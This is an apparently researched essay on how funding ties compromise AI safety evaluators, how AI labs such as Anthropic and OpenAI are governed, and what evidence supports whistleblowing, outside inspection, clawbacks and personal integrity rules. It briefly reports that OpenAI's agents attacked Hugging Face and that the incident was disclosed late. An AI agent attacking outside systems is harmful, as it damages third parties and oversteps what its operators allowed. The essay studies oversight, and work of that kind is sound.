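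In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the trials paid for by a drug company, the overall result favoured that company's drug. Their title describes the resulting contradiction: olanzapine beats risperidone, risperidone beats quetiapine, and quetiapine beats olanzapine.

One innocent explanation for part of the gap in the wider review is that companies fund trials of drugs they already expect to work, so their trials ought to succeed more often. But that can't easily explain why the antipsychotics beat one another in a circle.

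For AI safety, the drug trials suggest looking at which questions evaluators ask. A lab might invite outsiders to test whether its model helps people make biological weapons, a risk it has prepared safeguards for, but never to examine whether its launch schedule leaves time to act on the results. The evaluators could do excellent work and still falsely reassure the public. Rules against funders editing reports wouldn't prevent this.

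### Which money evaluators refuse

METR has one of the strictest funding policies in the field. It takes no payment from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* rules out donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was still open to gifts from individual lab employees, though not from senior decision-makers, and only if those gifts made up less than half its funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

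Some of those incentives remain. METR still accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its work and would otherwise have to buy. It doesn't name Coefficient among its supporters, but it does name the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spends the money of an early Anthropic investor. METR also receives money from pooled funds, and lab employees might contribute to those funds without directing their gifts to METR. A ban on employees' gifts is clear and easy to check, but it can't completely separate METR's funding from the industry.

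Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, accepts money from employees of AI developers and publishes the amounts. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees supplied 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees another 6%. Transluce has never done a paid evaluation. It bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and promises to disclose relevant funding alongside its findings.

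Publishing the percentage lets readers judge the conflict of interest, which is more than most nonprofits offer. But Transluce counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so the 32% would leave out an Anthropic engineer who quit in June and donated shares in July. That gap will matter more as newly rich employees leave. Disclosure also doesn't protect the evaluator's judgement. An organization that would lose a third of its income if it offended one company's staff has the same reason to be cautious whether or not it publishes the figure.

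Some other groups are less strict or less clear. Transformer reported in March 2026 that Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepted money from large AI labs. The Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from lab employees. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refused money from both the labs and their employees.

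Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky saw a difficulty with this requirement, writing that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits most likely to do the reviewing. If read narrowly, the rule might exclude only reviewers who own Anthropic shares, so a nonprofit that depends on donated shares could still qualify once it had sold them.

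Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a broader test, that evaluators should neither hold shares in the company nor depend on it financially. METR passes easily. Transluce would be a hard case, since it depends financially on the company's employees rather than the company. Accenture takes Anthropic's money, but it has about $70 billion in yearly revenue and could afford to lose the contract. Its larger conflict is its business group devoted to helping clients use Claude, since a damning report on Anthropic would hurt Accenture's own sales.

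Even if an evaluator refuses a lab's money, the lab still controls its access. In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and let them use internal tools. METR will publish its assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Some removals will be legitimate, for instance when a detail would help attackers. Readers can't distinguish these from removals that are merely convenient for Anthropic unless METR at least says how much it had to cut and why.

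### In defence of the funders and evaluators

Funders, evaluators and labs may agree for reasons other than money. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety work before Anthropic existed, and many of the people now at these organizations had read the same arguments and reached the same conclusions before any of them owned valuable shares. If they agree that testing advanced models is useful, they may sincerely believe it.

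The record also includes grants and reports that a purely self-interested funder would have avoided. Tallinn owes part of his fortune to AI investments, yet his funding priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. The Center for AI Safety received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023 and still organized the attack on Anthropic. METR published the weaknesses it found at OpenAI. Redwood Research, which worked with METR there, runs largely on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). These examples make it hard to believe that the funders simply buy silence. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic, because Coefficient has much closer ties to it than to OpenAI.

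Shared beliefs are a separate problem, even when people came by them innocently. Two reviewers with the same training and friends will tend to miss the same mistakes. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that people thinking separately in different organizations hedge better than the same people in one office, and warns that a single dominant funder can create a "party line". Coefficient Giving has accepted this, writing that others "can correct our blind spots and make new bets". It also said that many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from any one source.

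Other funders are growing, and Coefficient's expected share of the listed money fell by about 16 percentage points in a year. But the OpenAI Foundation accounts for about a fifth of the increase in total funding, so having more funders doesn't necessarily mean relying less on AI companies. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If AI shares crashed, several of the field's largest donors could have to cut back at once. The foundations, government bodies and finance workers who support METR are a better sign of independence, though their money is still a small part of the total.

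The most practical defence of taking the money is that refusing it would leave important work undone. Evaluators compete with labs for the same researchers, and Barnes wrote that pay at AI companies limited whom METR could hire. Without lab employees' gifts, Transluce would have had 38% less revenue in 2025. Few people outside the industry have both the money and the interest to replace those gifts. A strong evaluator with a known conflict of interest might protect the public better than a weaker one without one.

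METR shows that an evaluator can refuse the money and still attract large donations. But METR is the best-known organization of its kind, and a new group with no reputation may have nobody else to ask. It seems reasonable for such a group to take some money from lab employees while it looks for other donors. This becomes harder to justify if the share of its funding that comes from them keeps rising, or if the group tells the public it is independent without disclosing that share.

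### How one would recognize capture

An organization would be captured if it could no longer publish a conclusion that threatened its donors, whether or not anyone had asked it to hold back. As with ethical fading, sincerity is poor evidence of whether this has happened, but outsiders can compare what evaluators do.

Anthropic is working with several evaluators that are funded in different ways, including METR and Accenture. If they examined the same model with the same access, a consistent difference in how serious they found the risks would be some evidence that funding affects their judgement, especially if the paid evaluator always rated the risks as less serious. Someone could also repeat a random sample of their tests, as the technicians did in Gujarat. For judgements that can't be measured, outside experts could read the evidence without knowing who had paid for it and write their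 own conclusions.

Decisions about access and grants can also be checked for bias. It would be worrying if evaluators repeatedly lost access to a lab after criticizing it, while less critical ones kept theirs. It would also be worrying if funding grew more slowly for groups that recommended legal limits on AI than for groups with similar track records that helped labs improve voluntary policies. One refusal, like the one PauseAI US complained of, can't establish either pattern.

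Silence is harder to detect, but an anonymous survey could test Hendrycks's claim. It could ask leaders of AI safety groups whether they had dropped a project, softened a report or declined to sign a statement because of a funder, and if so, which one. Evaluators could also write down before a review which findings would lead them to recommend a delay. If they then made those findings but didn't recommend a delay, they would have to explain why.

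The most convincing evidence against capture would be an evaluator whose report found serious faults at Anthropic and prevented a launch, but who still kept both its access and the support of donors who owned Anthropic shares.

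## Which organizational structures reduce misconduct, and do AI labs have them?

Inspection by outsiders has the best evidence among safeguards against misconduct. In Gujarat, changing who chose and paid factories' auditors reduced pollution. Organizations more often rely on hotlines, codes of conduct, second signatures, independent directors and pay rules. AI labs have adopted several of these, mainly the ones with weaker evidence, and have only begun to allow outside inspection.

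Most of the research compares companies with and without a given safeguard, and such comparisons can mislead. A well-run company may both promote its hotline and commit less fraud, without one causing the other. Companies also add safeguards after a scandal, which can make a useful safeguard look harmful.

### Reporting channels and whistleblower protection

Companies whose employees use internal whistleblowing hotlines more often tend to face fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and the sums involved tend to be smaller. Stubben and Welch (2020) found this pattern in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, an analysis of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies.

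*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives effect sizes from an earlier version of the study. When use of the internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher, companies had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. They didn't have more reports to regulators, so reporting internally apparently wasn't a first step towards reporting externally.

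This is only a correlation. Companies with weaker governance and companies whose accounts showed more signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less, so good management could explain both the reports and the lack of lawsuits. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of misconduct, because an early report might lead a company to stop the misconduct or only to settle quietly with the victim before anyone sues.

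Employees who go outside the company can expose frauds that official watchdogs miss. In 2010 Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies had come to light, and found that employees exposed more of them than either auditors or the main financial regulator. In 82% of the cases where they could identify the whistleblower, the employee reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their duties changed significantly.

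Money seems to encourage people to report misconduct. American law lets someone who exposes fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. This matters most in health care, which gets much of its income from public programmes. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that the reward caused the difference.

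In 2010 Congress began offering rewards for tips about securities violations, but some companies already faced similar pressure under state laws. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee found that accounting fraud became less likely at the companies newly exposed to this pressure, relative to the others. Because the change in the law separated companies that might otherwise be alike, this natural experiment is stronger evidence than a simple comparison, though weaker than random assignment.

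Legal protection without a reward can be worth little. After the Enron scandal, Congress banned listed companies from retaliating against employees who reported fraud. Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years and found that only 3.6% of employees won at the initial stage. Some of the claims were presumably weak, but the government also rejected many on narrow legal grounds.

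### Whistleblower law for AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects AI staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

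Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who files a report, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. These duties make it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint.

SB 53's protection has two large gaps. It may not cover an engineer outside the safety staff who notices a danger, although older California law protects employees who report a suspected crime or regulatory violation to the government. SB 53 also covers only reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. That list doesn't include nonprofit evaluators such as METR, so the law might have done little for the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 if the dispute was over what they told METR.

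Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would cover more people, including contractors. It would also protect reports of serious dangers even where no specific law forbids the conduct, which matters because so little law applies to AI safety. Employees who won a retaliation claim could get their jobs back with double back pay, and employers couldn't make workers sign these rights away.

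A 2019 EU directive requires organizations with 50 or more staff to set up internal reporting channels and protect people who report breaches of EU law, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends these requirements to breaches of the act.

None of these measures includes rewards for whistleblowers, the feature with the best evidence. An employee of an AI company can receive one from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but only if the tip concerns a securities violation, such as misleading investors. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI, alleging that its agreements required staff to waive their right to such rewards.

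OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Anthropic promised in 2023 to create a way for staff to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine AI companies, urged the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to adopt and publicize a whistleblower policy. It judged Meta's policy reasonable on paper but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic received the highest grade for governance and accountability, a B, ahead of OpenAI's C and Google DeepMind's C-.

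Publishing a policy lets employees and outsiders see what the company has promised, but it doesn't show whether people trust the reporting channel. The number of reports would be more informative. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly summaries of the reports the office receives, though these will leave out most concerns that employees raise only inside a lab.

### Codes and training

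A code of conduct does little by itself. In 2010, Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño combined more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work. They found no detectable benefit from simply having a code, but fewer unethical choices where the organization enforced its code.

This evidence is also only correlational, and much of it comes from surveys. Employees who behave well may think better of their employer and assume that it enforces its rules. The finding still fits some famous failures. Enron had a 64-page code of ethics, but its board set aside the conflict-of-interest rules so that the chief financial officer could run partnerships that did business with the company.

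The AI equivalent of a code of conduct is the safety framework, which most leading Western labs have published. The Future of Life Institute concluded that these frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

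Companies can also enforce some rules more strictly than others. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two colleagues (2026) accused OpenAI of strict policing "of its own safety staff, but not of its own behavior". Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't a neutral observer, and OpenAI maintains that the dismissed researchers broke clear policies. But selective enforcement has a precedent at Wells Fargo, which punished thousands of junior employees while leaving the sales targets in place. A better sign that a lab enforces its framework would be a senior executive losing a bonus, a promotion or a job for breaking it.

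In 2009, Ethan Waples and colleagues combined 25 evaluations of business ethics courses and found a modest average benefit (d = 0.29). These evaluations mostly test what people know or how they reason about a case, which may have little to do with how they behave under pressure.

Better evidence comes from a licensing exam for American investment advisers. In 2010 the exam's designers shortened the section on rules and ethics to make room for technical material. Zachary Kowaleski, Andrew Sutherland and Felix Vetter compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had taken the version with more ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct, and more likely to leave an employer during a scandal.

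Nobody assigned the exams at random, so people who took the old version may have differed in other ways. Still, the result counts somewhat against Tenbrunsel and Messick's expectation that training would achieve little. The exam was very different from the online course that army squads had their smartest member take nine times, because advisers had to study for weeks and pass it to be allowed to work.

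AI engineers do not need a licence. No leading lab is known to have tested whether its staff training changes behaviour. A lab could test this cheaply by having randomly chosen teams work through realistic cases, such as a failed safety test two days before a launch, and later comparing how often those teams and the others reported problems.

### Second approvers

Experiments show that requiring two people to approve a decision can increase the abuse it is meant to prevent. In 2015 Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi had pairs roll dice in private. The first player rolled and reported a number, and the second saw that report before rolling and reporting their own. If the numbers matched, each player received that number in euros. Otherwise they got nothing.

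If pairs reported their die rolls honestly, they would match about 17% of the time. The pairs reported a match in about 82% of rounds, compared with about 55% when one person made both rolls alone. Some first players apparently reported a six whatever they had rolled, and their partners then reported a six as well, so lying became a way to cooperate.

In Michael Schikora's bribery game, corrupt decisions were more common when two officials had to agree than when one decided alone. The pairs' messages suggested that arguments about profit displaced concern for the people corruption would hurt.

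Weisel and Shalvi also found that pairs lied less when one player's pay no longer depended on the outcome, and it made little difference which player that was. These were small laboratory games among strangers, but random assignment makes it likely that shared profit caused much of the lying. This suggests that a second approver should gain nothing from approving.

AI labs rarely meet that condition. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both had to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, so both had a very large stake in the company. This arrangement resembled the game in which people lied most, though the two may have judged every case honestly.

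In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and recommends safeguards, but Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision. The group is therefore not a second approver. The Future of Life Institute recommended removing the leadership's power to override the group. The institute couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

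A lab could give the second vote to someone with a fixed salary and no shares, and have that person write down an opinion before hearing the chief executive's. The approver would still want to please colleagues and keep the job, so only someone outside the chief executive's control should be able to dismiss the approver.

### Do independent directors prevent misconduct?

The evidence that independent directors reduce misconduct is weaker than their popularity suggests. In 1996, Mark Beasley reported that 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud had fewer outsiders on their boards than 75 similar companies that hadn't. But Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha studied 159 companies that had to correct their accounts in 2000 and 2001, and found no link between the corrections and the independence of the board or its audit committee.

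Expertise seemed to matter more. Agrawal and Chadha found fewer corrections at companies where an independent director had financial expertise, and more corrections where the chief executive belonged to the founding family. Both studies found only correlations.

Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied companies that had to add outside directors after a change in American rules. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where they couldn't. The study measured profits and share prices, not misconduct, but the finding probably applies to misconduct too, because a director who can't understand a problem has to rely on the managers who may have caused it. AI labs are among the hardest businesses for an outsider to understand.

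### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike ordinary companies, Anthropic and OpenAI have both given an outside body power over the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make sure they do. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy.

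The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had this right since February. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. One of the five trustee seats was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November 2026.

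The company's co-founders control most of what remains. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, owned jointly by seven of them, that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors. Any four of the seven can decide how to use the share, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

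Investors have little direct power over Anthropic. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the listing, but their shares carry no general vote. This protects the company from shareholders who might demand a faster launch, but it also means ordinary shareholders couldn't remove founders who had stopped caring about safety.

The trust's independence is harder to judge than its formal powers. The founders helped select the first trustees, and the law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees must also notify a board committee before they appoint a fellow trustee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee under an exemption from Nasdaq's usual independence rules, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL. The notice gives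 management a chance to lobby over the appointment, though not a veto.

Trustees also have little control over a particular model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions but, according to the prospectus, has no authority over daily management or strategy. Frazier found no explicit requirement to refer the release of a dangerous model to the board. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires approval from both the board and the trust in some cases, but Anthropic can revise that policy.

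The board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience from a heavily regulated industry in which safety trials can stop a product. But neither man is an AI safety specialist, and Agrawal and Chadha's results suggest that relevant expertise matters more than independence alone. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

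### Who can overrule the trust?

From the beginning, Anthropic gave stockholders a way to override the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this a failsafe, and the required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. In June 2026, before the listing, Fortune (2026) likewise reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

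A failsafe is needed because five trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or corrupt, and somebody should be able to remove them. But the people who can remove them are those whose profits the trust exists to restrain. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that this might leave the trust with no real power.

The share listing made employees more important to Anthropic's governance. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if they have the support of the employees, who hold a class of shares that votes only on certain matters. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while the employees support it or are undecided. Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the board had the legal power to fire Altman but his employees threatened to leave. At Anthropic, employees would have a formal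 vote as well as being able to quit.

Outsiders can't fully check the arrangement because the agreement that governs the trust isn't public. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found nothing in the company charter then in force that provided for overruling the trust, and concluded that the provision must be in that agreement. The writer also noted that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four board seats. The board had three other directors, so the trust's appointees had no majority, and the chief executive could break a tie.

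No public evidence shows that Anthropic's trust has removed a director or blocked a release against management's wishes. The trustees may have changed decisions in private, or may never have needed to. Outsiders could judge the trust more fairly if Anthropic published the trust agreement and reported each year how often the trustees objected.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has broader formal powers. It can appoint and remove every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even when the model meets the company's thresholds. These powers appear in an agreement that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, so OpenAI can't simply edit them as it could a policy on its website.

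The people who hold these powers are less independent. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the tax law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made two partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

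The foundation also has a financial reason not to halt a launch, because its stake in OpenAI funds its charitable work and a halt could reduce its budget. Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they don't face that conflict.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it can choose | Four of seven | All |
| Own financial interest | None | About 26% of the company |
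| Power over a model release | Mainly through the board; approval in some cases under a policy Anthropic can revise | Its safety committee can halt a release |
| Main weakness | Founders and employees may be able to overrule it | Many of its directors also sit on the company's board |
| Public use of its main powers against management | None known | None known since the 2025 agreement |

It isn't clear whether the safety committee had any part in OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. A critic quoted by Fortune speculated that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public. Such a request would show how much the foundation's powers constrain the company.

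### Auditors inside the company

Outside inspections have the strongest evidence of any structure here. California's workplace safety regulator randomly selects some companies in hazardous industries for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected companies with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. Their 2012 study found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

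Because the inspections were assigned at random, they probably caused the improvement. But the inspectors could impose fines and order repairs, which AI evaluators can't do. Injuries are also easier to count than evasive answers or neglected promises, and some injuries may have resulted from ignorance of a hazard rather than misconduct.

Auditors who stay close to a company learn more about it but may become less critical. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Some factories had probably improved since the last visit, so this correlation doesn't prove that familiarity made auditors less critical, but it is a reason to rotate auditors who work inside an AI lab.

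In late September 2026, about two weeks after Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's, Greg Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for OpenAI. According to Koch, one of its four commitments was to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it.

Two days after Brockman signed, OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. According to Koch, Mikita Balesni said he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI says the dismissals were for breaches of its rules. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to keep its promise to evaluators and to state clearly how employees may work with them.

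That second request may matter as much as the promise. An evaluator working inside the lab depends on employees to explain which logs exist, which tests failed and what happened before the events in the official account. If employees think they could be fired for speaking frankly, the evaluator will learn little more than an outsider would.

OpenAI's record in 2026 also shows why inside access would be useful. Koch says OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman admitted that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked". An embedded evaluator could have learned of such incidents within days and, if its agreement allowed, told the public or a regulator.

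Anthropic has moved further in practice by admitting six METR employees in October. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as committing the company to embedded evaluators on its own, while leaving other ways of slowing down to the industry as a whole. Neither lab has given evaluators the power to stop a launch, and the arrangements are too new to know whether they change what a lab does.

### Pay

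Most senior people at AI labs own shares, so they gain when the company grows and may lose when it delays a product. It is unclear whether this leads to misconduct. In 2007, Jap Efendi, Anup Srivastava and Edward Swanson found that companies were much more likely to misstate their accounts when the chief executive held stock options that had become very valuable. In 2010, Christopher Armstrong, Alan Jagolinzer and David Larcker matched companies more carefully and found no such link. If anything, executives with more equity had fewer accounting irregularities. Both studies are correlational.

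Companies can try to make executives think longer term by deferring their pay for years or by using clawbacks, which let the company take pay back after a failure. Several studies have found that American companies had to correct their accounts less often after adopting clawbacks. But the companies did so voluntarily, so they may already have been planning to behave better. Lilian Chan and colleagues found that some of them also began to raise their profits in ways a clawback didn't cover, such as cutting research spending.

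Researchers at the Bank of England tested similar rules in a laboratory. Participants took less risk when they could lose an unpaid bonus, but the effect weakened when the bonus depended on reaching a demanding target or outperforming others. Such rules may therefore work less well at AI labs, which compete fiercely.

A clawback also needs somebody willing to use it. Wells Fargo's board took back about $69 million from John Stumpf, but only after the scandal became public. The threat might have deterred more misconduct if the bank had clawed back a senior manager's pay after its investigator's warning in 2004.

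American stock exchanges now require listed companies to have a policy for clawing back pay when they have to correct their accounts. The requirement has applied to Anthropic since its November listing. The policy wouldn't apply if Anthropic released a dangerous model or misreported a safety test, unless that also made its accounts wrong. No leading lab is known to take back pay for a safety failure.

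Taking back an ordinary bonus would hardly affect the founders. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, according to the Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). He reportedly owned about 2% of Anthropic before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. At the listing value of $1.5 trillion, that stake would be worth about $30 billion, more than 1,600 times his 2025 pay. He has pledged to give away four-fifths of it, which would leave him about $6 billion.

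A safety clawback would therefore have to apply to shares. A lab could hold back part of executives' equity for several years after each major release, and cancel it if they had concealed a serious risk. The rule should punish concealment and not every accident, because executives who could lose billions over an accident would have a strong reason to hide it. An outside panel should decide whether to cancel shares, because a company can misuse that power. OpenAI did so when it threatened the equity of departing employees who wouldn't promise to keep quiet.

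### Evidence and adoption compared

The table ranks the structures by the strength of the evidence for them, strongest first, and separately by how widely the leading AI labs have adopted them. Both rankings are rough judgements, and structures in adjacent places differ little.

| Structure | Evidence rank | Best evidence | Adoption rank | Position at AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | 1 | Random assignment in real industries | 5 | Begun at Anthropic, promised at OpenAI; effects unknown |
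| Whistleblower rewards and protection | 2 | Natural experiment for rewards; weak results for protection alone | 4 | Narrow protection in California; no AI-specific rewards |
| Demanding ethics training | 3 | Natural experiment from a licensing exam | 6 | No licensing; little public information about courses |
| Second approver with separate pay | 4 | Small laboratory experiments | 7 | Rare; approvers usually own shares |
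| Internal reporting channels | 5 | Correlation only | 2 | Common at the largest Western labs; use unknown |
| Enforced codes | 6 | Correlation only | 1 | Published frameworks common; enforcement unclear |
| Deferred pay and clawbacks | 7 | Mostly correlation only, plus a laboratory experiment | 8 | None known for safety failures |
| Independent boards and trusts | 8 | Correlation only for misconduct, with conflicting results | 3 | Strong formal powers at Anthropic and OpenAI; largely untested |

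## Which personal rules help people resist rationalization?

An employee or a grantmaker usually can't bring in outside inspectors or change how executives are paid, but anyone can adopt rules for their own conduct. The best tested of these is a promise to be honest about one specific thing. The evidence is weaker for training people to look for signs that they are wrong, and for letting somebody else decide when to stop a project. Some of the most popular advice, such as imagining a decision on the front page of a newspaper, seems not to have been tested directly.

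Tenbrunsel and Messick named four enablers of ethical fading: euphemism, the slippery slope, mistakes about who or what caused a wrong, and the limits of one's own viewpoint. Matching a personal rule to one of these takes some guesswork, because the experiments measured cheating, confidence or bias, not whether people had stopped noticing an ethical question.

### Why keep a rule when breaking it looks better?

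Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that people may have evolved to seek power while sincerely believing they would use it for everyone's good. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". On this view, someone who feels that taking power would be righteous should treat the feeling as weak evidence, since they would probably have it whether or not they were right.

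His remedy is a rule against the behaviour the bias produces. Nobody should cheat to gain power, even if doing so really would help the tribe. He considered forbidding it only when it *seems* to help the tribe, but expected people to reply that in their own case it really would.

Yudkowsky judges conduct by its results and doesn't think such rules are sacred. He thinks people get better results if they don't trust their own judgement on certain questions. He wouldn't impose the same rule on an AI that estimated consequences accurately and had no tendency to be corrupted by power.

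A made-up example shows how someone with fairly good judgment can do badly without a rule. Suppose they are tempted to break a rule in 100 situations, and breaking it would be right in 5. They recognize 90% of those 5, so they break the rule rightly 4.5 times on average. But they also misjudge 20% of the other 95, so they break it wrongly 19 times. They are therefore right only about a fifth of the times they break the rule.

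Someone who always kept the rule would make 5 mistakes instead of 19.5. Using personal judgement would still be better overall if the average justified exception did more than about four times as much good as the average unjustified exception did harm. The table shows how these results change under different assumptions.

| Illustrative case | Breaking is right | Justified exceptions spotted | Other cases wrongly approved | Right to break | Wrong to break | Share right |
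|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5 in 100 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 19 | 19% |
| Spots every justified exception | 5 in 100 | 100% | 20% | 5 | 19 | 21% |
| Approves fewer bad exceptions | 5 in 100 | 90% | 5% | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% |
| Rule is often wrong | 30 in 100 | 90% | 20% | 27 | 14 | 66% |

Getting better at spotting real exceptions hardly helps, because there are so few of them. Approving fewer unjustified exceptions helps much more. The last row shows that the argument works only for rules that people should rarely break. A rule against lying to regulators probably qualifies, but a company rule against ever talking to outsiders may not.

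### A rule that leaves room for judgement

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more flexible rule in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He weighs the consequences of each option as usual, but pretends that if he chooses one, everybody will know that he is "the kind of person who picks that option". If he is tempted to break a promise, he considers the downside of the other person having known all along that he would break it in these circumstances. If he is tempted to pass on a secret, he considers that the person who confided in him might never have done so had they known he would share it.

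A lab that wanted to skip a promised safety test would then have to ask whether officials would have relied on the promise if they had known the lab would break it in a busy month, not only whether anyone would find out.

Christiano thinks this reasoning still applies when discovery is unlikely. Suppose Alice has a 5% chance of catching Bob cheating instead of a 50% chance. If she does catch him, she has reason to react about ten times as strongly, partly because she rarely sees how he behaves when he thinks he is safe. The lower chance of discovery therefore helps Bob much less than he might expect.

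Christiano rejects the simpler rule that people must never break their word. He finds it too demanding, because the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any. He also finds it too weak, because an ally who keeps only to the literal words of a promise isn't much better than one with no scruples. He admits that he would probably lie if declining to answer would give away a secret.

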